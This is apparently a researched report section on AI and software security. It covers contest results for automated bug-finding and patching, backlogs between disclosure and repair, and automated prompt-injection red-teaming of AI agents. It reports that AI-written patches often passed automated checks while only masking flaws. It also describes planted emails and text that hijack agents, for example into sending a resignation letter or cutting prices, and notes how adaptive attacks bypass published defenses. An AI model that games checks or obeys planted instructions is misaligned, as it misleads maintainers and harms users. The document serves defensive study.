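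Given DARPA's total of 54, these numbers imply that seven flaws were found by neither the fuzzers nor the contest systems, and that the systems missed two others that ordinary fuzzing could find. Some failures were mundane. One flaw in systemd, a program that manages Linux computers, caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tested each proof once threw out valid proofs. Two flaws in curl were harder because the input had to survive cryptographic calculations, which the models kept getting wrong.

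To test repair, the researchers gave proofs of the flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and to one of Atlantis's patching agents. Claude Code correctly repaired 33 flaws and the Atlantis agent 31. Together they repaired 36 different flaws. The contest systems repaired 16 flaws that neither agent did, but failed to repair nine that at least one agent did. The two agents had an easier job, since they started with a proof and didn't have to share time and machines with dozens of other tasks.

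The comparison can't show which techniques were worth the effort. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that finding out would require rebuilding seven very different systems on one platform and testing their parts under equal conditions.

### Reliability and the ranking

The ranking depended largely on which systems kept working. Team 42-b3yond-6ug produced nearly as many valid proofs as the winner but finished sixth because, by its own account, it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code. Lacrosse's scheduling machine ran out of memory, after which the system did almost nothing. Its output was more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

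Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, then nearly stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the contest's seven phases. The likely trigger was a Wireshark task that needed about a terabyte of disk space for compiled files. Many of the flaws that basic techniques could handle came in the later phases, so systems had to still be running to score points for them.

Team Atlanta came close to a worse failure. To keep Atlantis from modifying the fuzzing targets, its programmers had set it to skip any file with "fuzz" in its path. Hours before the deadline, they noticed that the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names used for testing, which would have stopped Atlantis from patching anything. The final did not use such names, but the team could not have known that.

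The team had divided Atlantis into several independent systems that worked in different ways, so that one failure wouldn't stop the rest. Even so, Atlantis silently failed on every task involving POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files.

Members of the winning team, Team Atlanta, led the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, so readers might be wary of its finding that credits the winner's engineering. But the analysis also had coauthors from two rival teams and the contest's organizer, and the researchers had the official logs. Their finding also weakens any claim that Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, won because its methods for finding flaws were much better than everyone else's.

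### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Testing a patch against a proof shows only that the patch stops one particular input, and other inputs may still trigger the flaw. A patch can also stop a program from crashing by making it ignore every error, without fixing the flaw. Team Atlanta therefore calls a patch that passes this test only "likely correct".

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code wrote 53 patches that passed all the automated checks, but human reviewers found that 20 of them (38%) were wrong. For the Atlantis agent, 26 of the 57 patches that passed (46%) were wrong.

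Some of these patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, an agent would stop an infinite loop by setting an arbitrary limit on repetitions. Others closed one path to the flaw and left another open, as when an agent hardened a parser but omitted a critical security setting. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures, an error the project's tests didn't check for. Another introduced a memory leak. In Wireshark, agents trusted the length stated in a network packet because they didn't know which length the program had verified.

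Wrong patches like these can do more harm than an open bug report, because the maintainers may believe the flaw is fixed, and an attacker who reads the patch learns where to look for it.

In the contest, 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of Trail of Bits' were correct. Shellphish got all 11 of its patches right. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, which probably helped. Zhang and colleagues think Shellphish may also have had easier flaws to patch. The more accurate systems generally tested a patch against several proofs, fuzzed the patched program or had a language model criticize the patch.

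The systems sometimes repaired flaws they had not proved. Shadowsocks, a program for bypassing internet censorship, had the same planted error at five places in one long function. Three systems patched places where they had not proved the error, some because they recognized the pattern and repaired every instance.

Systems often could not tell whether a reported flaw was real without running code. The organizers sent out 13 static analysis reports, of which eight were true. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug classified ten correctly and Shellphish's classified nine, compared with the eight that a system would get right by calling every report true.

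*PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organizers caught the incorrect patches through manual checks after the contest. A defender who wants repairs at machine speed has to skip those checks or wait for them.

### Without opponents, users or hostile text

No one in the final tried to get around a patch. The organizers tested each patch against the proofs from all seven teams, but the systems had written those proofs for the original flaw, without seeing the patch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest could let systems attack their competitors' patches. A proof only had to make the program fail. Systems earned no points for turning that failure into a working exploit, which the 2016 contest had required, so the results provide little evidence of how well these systems could attack.

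A system's work ended when it submitted its patch. No maintainer had to accept the patch and no user had to install it. The real flaws did have to go through the usual private reporting to maintainers, which was still under way when Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026. The organizers supplied build scripts, as well as fuzzing targets for every scored task. They included five tasks without targets but did not score them. A project outside OSS-Fuzz may have no targets, so someone would have to write them first.

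The teams used mid-2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Zhang and colleagues say that models got sharply better at finding and repairing flaws in early 2026, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview among others. The finalists therefore probably found and fixed a smaller share of flaws than current systems would.

The contest also gave no one a way to attack the defending systems. All seven used language models to read source code, and several also used them to judge the static analysis reports. The organizers chose this material and kept the systems off the open internet. They included false reports to test the systems' judgment, not to take control of them. Outside a contest, strangers can contribute code, comments and bug reports to an open-source project. A system that reads these is as exposed to prompt injection as the employee's assistant is when it reads her mail,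 and the system can change software that other people run.

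## Do repairs reach users before attackers can exploit the same flaws?

A system in the AI Cyber Challenge was done once it submitted a patch. Outside a contest, a patch protects users only after the maintainers release it and users install it. Until then, an attacker who learns of the flaw can still exploit it. AI has shortened some of these steps far more than others.

### One flaw from discovery to installation

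By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Programs rely on such libraries to check that a server is not an impostor. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model also built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates used in that check, making a fake site for a bank or an email provider look genuine. If the employee's assistant had fetched her mail through a program containing the flawed library, it could have given her login details to an attacker's server.

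After a discovery like this, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes to the maintainers. The maintainers decide whether they agree, write and test a patch, and publish a new version. Because wolfSSL is a component of other products, each manufacturer has to build the new version into its own update, which each owner has to install. The wolfSSL maintainers had patched the flaw by late May, but a device keeps the flaw if its manufacturer never issues an update.

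AI can find a flaw and help write the report, the patch and the tests. People still decide whether the report is right, whether the patch is safe to release and when to interrupt a working system to install it. Anthropic says progress in software security used to be limited by how fast anyone could find flaws, and is now limited by how fast people can verify, report and patch them.

### What current models find

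Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations in April 2026 under Project Glasswing, a program to secure important software before attackers have similar models. In the first month, these partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team considered the false alarm rate lower than that of human testers.

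OpenAI's equivalent is Codex Security, a tool that scans code and proposes repairs. In a 30-day period before its March 2026 launch, it examined 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to The Hacker News (2026). By June it had scanned more than 30 million changes. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) says that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed and that software had judged over 500,000 more to be fixed. The human-reviewed count is safer to rely on, but it includes findings of every kind, many of which an attacker could never have used.

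Google has published smaller totals for its own agents. In July 2025 it said that Big Sleep, which searches for vulnerabilities, had found a flaw in the database SQLite that attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. In October 2025 it said that CodeMender, which writes patches, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, each reviewed by a person.

### What current models exploit

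An attacker usually needs a working exploit as well as a flaw, and the latest models have improved most at developing exploits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model except that Fable has extra safeguards for general release. Anthropic tested Mythos with safeguards off.

In one test, AI models received crashes from Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories, and had to turn each category into an exploit that could read and copy a secret file. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), compared with 88.4% for its predecessor, Mythos 5, and 52.4% for Claude Opus 5. Mozilla had already patched these flaws in the next version of Firefox. The test ran only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that normally keeps a hostile web page away from the rest of the computer, so the success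 rates don't measure how often the models could break into Firefox users' machines.

In a second test, the model had to find and exploit a new flaw in software from Google's OSS-Fuzz program, with all known flaws patched. Mythos 5.1 found at least a memory-safety crash in 78.7% of trials, about the same as Mythos 5 (80.0%) and Opus 5 (79.4%). But Mythos 5.1, the newest of the three, was better at exploiting the flaws. It took full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, out of roughly 830 entry points, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5.

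In *Path to Astra* (2026), also from September 1, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. In tests directed by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them so that opening a file in the browser ran commands on the computer, outside the browser's sandbox. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

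Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more modest results from an outside test on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". So these models can't break into everything, but a defender would be unwise to assume a flaw will go unexploited just because exploiting it takes rare skill.

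### The queue between report and patch

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source flaws its models have found. The table compares them with the totals for May 22, which Anthropic gave in its Glasswing update and Openwall (2026) recorded at the time. The last row is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
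| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, while the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Anthropic removed many duplicate reports before the November count, so the real growth may have been larger (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

Many flaws had not reached the maintainers. By November, outside firms had checked 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 reports had gone out after this check. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly, without the outside check. It says many confirmed flaws are still waiting to be reported because it and its partners lack the capacity.

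In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why so few flaws had patches: most reports were less than 90 days old, it was probably missing some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. The age of the reports now explains much less. Even if all 629 patches belonged to reports sent by May 22, about 60% of those reports would still have been unpatched five months later, unless many of them were duplicates. Serious flaws may also take longer to patch than the two-week average Anthropic stated. When it gave that figure, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, and an average over patched flaws leaves out the ones that take longer.

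Some of the backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws when its detailed list showed 202. Maintainers had fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that nobody outside Anthropic could check its data. These criticisms are a good reason to distrust the exact numbers and severity labels, but they don't shorten the backlog, because maintainers have to read a report before they can tell that it is minor.

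Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a download tool with billions of installations. His talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), describe two waves of AI reports. The earlier reports confidently described functions that did not exist and crashes that did not happen, and he ended the project's cash rewards for bug reports on February 1, 2026. The later ones are mostly accurate about the code but often wrong about whether a bug endangers anyone. Because they are better, they take longer to assess, from hours to days each. Once he has confirmed a vulnerability, the fix is usually quick. Several people also run the same AI tools and report the same flaw.

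Stenberg quotes an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells software security tools. An AI scan of one company's application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times the price of the scan, not counting repairs. The estimate assumes that people read every finding, but developers are now trying to automate that work.

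AI can also write patches, but in the AI Cyber Challenge study many patches that passed every automated check were still wrong. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) discusses a later study with a similar result. A maintainer who installs such patches without reading them would clear the queue but leave many of the flaws in place.

Companies can repair their own code faster than open-source projects can, because they don't have to persuade an outside volunteer to read a report. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its scanning product Claude Security, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over 20 times the number of patches then known to have come from Anthropic's open-source reports. To help open-source maintainers, OpenAI funds Patch the Planet, a program in which security researchers check and deduplicate reports and patches before a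 maintainer sees them. Projects merged dozens of patches during its first five-day sprint. This approach looks more promising than sending reports faster, which some maintainers have asked Anthropic not to do.

### How a patch gives away the flaw

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and keep it secret until a patch is ready. In open-source software, releasing the patch ends much of that secrecy, because anyone can compare the code before and after the change and see what the maintainers repaired. An attacker who understands the change then knows where the flaw is in every copy that hasn't been patched.

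Comparing software before and after a repair to find the flaw used to take an expert, often for days. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, now measures how well models do a similar task. For each of 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, the model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that repairs it, and must write an exploit. Mythos 5.1 achieved complete control in 222 of 410 runs. OpenAI reported a perfect score for Astra, though the two models' developers ran the benchmark under different conditions. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI then tested it on 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra outperformed its predecessor by a wide margin there too, and it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

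Attackers can learn of a flaw before its repair is officially released, because maintainers often add the repair to the main copy of their code first and carry it over to the released versions later, or forget to. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, reports that these gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can also turn other public clues into exploits, and that keeping a flaw secret while a project prepares its release is therefore less useful.

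Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* responds to the pace and scale of AI discovery by shortening the usual wait before public disclosure from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest. The change applies to flaws Anthropic reports from January 1, 2027. The company will generally withhold full technical details for another 30 days after a patch appears. This delay stops attackers who need those details, but gives less protection against attackers whose models can work out the flaw from the patch. The shorter deadline also puts more pressure on maintainers who already can't keep up, although Anthropic says it will agree on a pace with them and may grant two more weeks to those making progress.

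Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that for flaws first exploited in 2023, attackers took an average of five days to exploit a flaw after its patch appeared. The average for 2018 and 2019 was 63 days. AI can't explain most of this drop, because it came before models could do what Mythos and Astra do. Defenders therefore already had very little time to install patches before such models existed.

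### Why installation is slow

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, an article on the AI Cyber Challenge, reports a much longer delay in health care. Jen Roberts of ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped fund the contest, said that in health care "it takes 491 days on average to patch software." People often repeat the figure as a fact about hospitals, but Roberts was speaking of the whole health care sector. The article doesn't specify which systems the average covers or how it was measured, and a few machines that go years without an update could raise it a great deal. The figure is best taken as a sign that delays of a year or more are common in the sector. Delays may also vary within a hospital, where a mail server may well get its patches sooner than a scanner on a ward.

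Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, and automating updates wherever the organization can accept the risk of an outage. Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026) lists mid-November outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, which suggest that hurried patches are breaking things. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says that installing patches is harder to speed up than attacking, because teams must coordinate and work carefully to avoid unintended damage.

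The number of patches to install is also growing. Hendrix and Faler report that the number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for all of 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in its monthly update for July, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found. Experts disagree about what comes next. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs in early November that the wave of AI-prompted patches had peaked, but days later Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, expected a bigger wave within months. In October, the security company Dataminr questioned whether the increase in break-ins that many people feared was happening at all. The number of published flaws doesn't show whether it was, since attackers never use most of them.

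### Giving defenders the stronger models first

Anthropic and OpenAI try to give defenders a head start through staged access. They first offer their models' strongest hacking abilities to organizations they have vetted, so that those organizations can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model.

Access to Mythos Preview grew from about 50 organizations to about 200, according to SC Media. On June 9, nine weeks after the program began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block cybersecurity tasks or pass them to an older model. Fable 5.1 has similar safeguards, and Anthropic says they leave its hacking performance nearly identical to that of the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 does let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, because maintainers need that ability, but attackers can also use it on open-source code. Anthropic mainly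 withholds help with exploits and with searching programs whose source code isn't available.

OpenAI calls its scheme Trusted Access for Cyber. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 with stronger safeguards, and at first let only a small group of testers use it for the most advanced security work. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get prohibited hacking help, up from 59% for its predecessor. Other safeguards, including classifiers and account monitoring, would have to catch the remaining attempts, about one in twelve.

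A head start helps only the people who get it, and Glasswing partners originally had to keep their findings inside the program. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic relaxed this rule in May, after lawmakers and others argued that it could put smaller organizations at a disadvantage. Governments can also interrupt access. The US placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June and lifted them about two and a half weeks later, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

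The size of the head start is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays the objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. If so, restricting Mythos Preview kept this level of hacking ability scarce only while rival companies' models were weaker or also restricted.

### Models that anyone can download

Staged access depends on the developer running the model on its own computers, where it can vet users, block requests and close accounts. Users can download an open-weight model, run it without those controls and train it further. Staged access therefore gives defenders extra time only until an open-weight model becomes good enough at hacking.

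In May, Anthropic expected many companies to soon develop models as capable as Mythos Preview. It warned that if a company released one without strong safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software far more cheaply and easily.

A developer could leave material about cyberattacks out of an open-weight model's training data. That would probably remove only part of the model's ability to hack, because much of hacking is ordinary programming and reasoning about what a program does. A developer can't easily remove those skills and still offer a good coding model. Someone who downloads the weights could also try to train the model on the missing material.

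The pace of repairs gives a rough idea of how much a delay helps defenders. On November 2, 209 days after Project Glasswing began on April 7, maintainers had still not patched about 4,460 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Even if an open-weight model took seven months to catch up with Mythos Preview, most of those flaws would still be open when it arrived. A well-staffed company can find and repair many flaws in its own products in seven months, but that is less than half the 491 days that Roberts gave for health care.

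The National Academies judged that controlled access may give defenders time but is unlikely to last, because the technology spreads quickly around the world. On this evidence, controlled access gave Mozilla and Cloudflare useful time, but gave much less to volunteer maintainers and organizations that install updates slowly.

### The software underneath an assistant

The employee's assistant depends on software repaired at each of these speeds. Browsers are probably the best case, because their makers are large, control their own code and can update users automatically. Even so, Google took about ten weeks to release a fix for the Gemini panel flaw after Unit 42 reported it. Models have also shown some of their strongest exploitation results against browsers, and an assistant that browses all day opens far more pages than its user would.

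An assistant that runs on its provider's servers has a similar advantage, because the provider can patch it once for every user. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a home computer has to install each new version, and that computer may hold credentials for the owner's mail and files.

The operator of a hosted connector, a program that links an assistant to a mailbox or calendar, can update it for everyone, but users have to update connectors installed on their own machines. Either kind may contain libraries that are waiting for a volunteer to patch them. The servers that connectors reach have the same problem. Anthropic's list of disclosed flaws includes some in the mail server Exim, the web server nginx, the encryption library OpenSSL and the office suite LibreOffice. An attacker who takes over a mail server can read an employee's messages without misleading her assistant.

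Because some patches will arrive late, Anthropic also recommends protections that don't depend on any single patch, such as hardened default settings, two-factor authentication and complete logs. The equivalent for an assistant is to give each connector as little access as possible, so that an unpatched flaw in the calendar connector exposes the calendar but not the mailbox.

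## How does an AI system search for ways to mislead an assistant?

An assistant can act on instructions planted in an email even when the software around it is fully patched. An AI system can search for text that has this effect, much as a fuzzer searches for inputs that crash a program. The most detailed public accounts of such a search come from OpenAI, which attacks its own products to find weaknesses before outsiders do.

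### OpenAI's automated attacker

In December 2025 OpenAI described an automated attacker that looks for prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for misleading the browser agent.

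The attacker works in a loop:

1. It proposes a piece of text to plant where the agent will read it.
2. A simulator runs the agent as if it had come across that text during a task.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the text in light of that record and tries again, several times if necessary, before settling on a final version.

The attacker can learn much more from the record than from a pass or fail verdict, because the record shows how the agent interpreted the text and what it did next. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outside users, so an outsider running the same kind of search can learn less.

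In the example OpenAI published, the attacker placed an email containing malicious instructions in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

Most earlier automated tools only got an agent to produce a particular phrase or take a single unintended step. OpenAI says its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker learns whether it has succeeded only at the end of such a long task, and OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can handle rare and late rewards. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in outside reports or in OpenAI's human red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission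 to find its weaknesses.

### From a successful attack to a retrained agent

When the attacker finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent on it, concentrating on the attacks that currently succeed. This adversarial training is meant to teach the agent to ignore the planted instructions and carry on with the user's task. Records of successful attacks can also expose weaknesses outside the model, so OpenAI uses these records to improve its monitoring, the model's safety instructions and other safeguards. If OpenAI sees real attackers using a new technique, it can imitate that technique and train against it too.

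The December 2025 round produced a new version of the browser agent, which OpenAI gave to all Atlas users. OpenAI did not publish how much the update helped, and a spokesperson would not say whether successful attacks had measurably declined, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, said in Nolan's (2025) *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that this kind of testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem. OpenAI partly agrees, since it expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection.

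OpenAI published a stronger attacker in July 2026, and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes it in much more detail. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, trained alongside a group of defending models. It earned a reward for each valid attack that worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders learned to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red had to find another. The training took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models.

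GPT-Red could usually change only one thing the defender read, such as an email, a web page or a small set of files. Automated checks rejected attacks that changed anything a real outsider could not control, because GPT-Red could otherwise have earned its reward by cheating. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a model for public release. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, says the company keeps the attacker internal so that nobody else can use its skills.

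### Tests of published defenses

Two months before OpenAI described the Atlas attacker, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations reported tests of 12 published defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The original evaluations of most of these defenses had found attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed collections of known attacks or general attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defense. The new tests used adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to how a particular target and its defenses behave.

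The table shows the share of test cases in which the adaptive attacks succeeded. RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaking, and the other ten defenses target prompt injection.

| Type of defense | Defenses | Adaptive attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
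| A separate detector that screens text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A secret check that the attacker is assumed not to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 76% to 95% for MELON |

These results are for the best attack on each defense, and some depend heavily on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, one automated attack succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defense, and in 75% with no defense.

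The researchers used four classes of attacker. The first calculated changes to the text from the target model's internal workings, a method the researchers found unreliable. The second was a model trained by reinforcement learning. The third was a search program that kept the most promising attempts and had a language model vary them. The fourth was people, more than 500 of whom entered an online contest with cash prizes.

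The researchers could compare the contest with the search program in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 tries at each. That comparison favors the humans, because it combines the successes of several hundred people but includes only a single run of the program. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

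Those results describe the models of 2025, and automated attackers have improved since. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of another public contest and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Part of that gap comes from testing attacks on the target first. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans without such testing and did much better with it. The two studies also measure human success differently. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone broke it, while Wallace and colleagues report an average. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers.

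Newer models can still be misled. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust target. As a target, it resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the full query limit.

A test with few attack attempts can make a defense look better than it is. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which an automated attacker typed its attacks directly to the model. The strongest defenses that relied on the model's own judgment held for 247 to 277 rounds, then failed almost completely. They would have appeared secure in a test that stopped after 200 rounds.

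Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defenses, in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted content. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such an agent could not have succeeded. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* noted that defenses enforcing limits outside the model had still not been tested against adaptive attacks of this kind. The high success rates from 2025 are therefore evidence against defenses that depend on a model recognizing an attack, but they provide little evidence about limits on what the agent can do.

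### How the search differs from fuzzing

Nasr and colleagues mention fuzzing as one of the few areas of security where the search for attacks is simple enough to automate. Searching for prompt injections follows the same basic steps of generating an input, running the target and keeping what works, but almost every part of the process is messier.

In a simulated mailbox, a tester can check whether the agent sent a letter of resignation, so success is often as clear as a fuzzer's crash. The result is less dependable than a crash, though, and Nasr and colleagues needed human judges to settle disputed results in their contest. Because an attack may not work every time, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each one succeeded over several trials. A fuzzer can also measure partial progress by checking whether an input reached new code. Attacks on agents have no such measure, so the attacker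 reads the agent's reasoning if it can, or has another model estimate how close the attempt came.

Each try also takes far longer, because an attack on an agent has to wait for a language model to read, reason and act its way through a task. The search program was limited to 800 tries per scenario, which a fast fuzzer could run in less than a second. It rarely needed that many, and where it succeeded, the median number of tries ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defense. Unlike a program that changes bytes at random, a language model can write a plausible attack from the start and can read why it failed.

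Getting enough variety is harder. Code coverage guides a fuzzer toward parts of the program it hasn't tried, but nobody has an equivalent measure for the ways to mislead a language model. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* says that earlier automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. Rewarding an attacker only for success encourages it to repeat what works. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses made its strategies more varied.

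He, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *PIPETTE* that a larger collection of attacks can train a weaker defense if the attacks are repetitive. They ran two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small open model Qwen3-4B, then retrained one copy of the model on each attacker's successes. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the 560 practice tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, gives the number of working attacks as 7,132 and 4,282, respectively. Yet the model trained on PISmith's collection was weaker. The most effective of three attacks that neither model had seen misled it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the model trained on RL-Hammer's collection.

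The attacker that found more successes produced the weaker model in three of the four setups the researchers tried. They attribute this at least partly to attackers reusing a few strategies in new words. Both attackers had methods for encouraging variety, but those methods measured differences in the text, which an attacker can produce without changing its strategy. The sample was small, at forty tasks, and the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already worked.

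PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, groups successful attacks by strategy and gives the attacker an extra reward for using a new one, which makes it more like a coverage-guided fuzzer. After three models were trained with PIPETTE, attackers that could keep revising their attacks, for around 250 tries in Zorz's account, misled them on at most four of the same 40 tasks. A vendor's claim to have tested its agent on thousands of successful attacks therefore means little without some measure of how different those attacks were.

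It is also harder to predict whether an attack found on one model will work on another. An input that crashes one copy of a program will usually crash every copy of that version. When Wallace and colleagues tried attacks found against one of nine models on the other eight, some worked and others didn't. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested jailbreaking and found that the weak points of three Anthropic models barely overlapped.

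A close copy of the target can be enough for practice, however. OpenAI let GPT-Red practice on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office before attacking the real agent. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, getting the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it also for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

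### Retraining as a repair

An engineer can read a software patch and often explain why the flaw is gone. Retraining adjusts numbers throughout a model, and nobody can point to the ones that made it vulnerable. The main way to check the repair is to attack the model again and count the successes, which shows how it handles those attacks but can't rule out that others would succeed. Many of the software patches that AI agents wrote in the AI Cyber Challenge study were wrong, but reviewers could read them and identify the errors.

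A retrained model might have learned to recognize only the attacks in its training. MetaSecAlign, one of the 12 defenses in the 2025 tests, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but the rate was 96% against an adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier research on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Models in that research gained real protection when researchers produced new attacks against them during training, but only against the kinds of attack used.

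OpenAI's results with GPT-5.6 suggest that retraining against a better attacker can help a model resist a wider range of attacks it has not trained on. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on whole groups of tasks left out of training, including agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these new attacks, depending on the test. When GPT-Red could practice on GPT-5.6 in the rebuilt contest scenarios, under 4% of its attempts succeeded. That test did not include the other safeguards that OpenAI puts around its products.

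These results are good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned more than a list of old attacks. They are weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker that uses different methods, because GPT-Red wrote the attacks in most of these tests. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection that people wrote for a contest in late 2025, but that was before the model existed.

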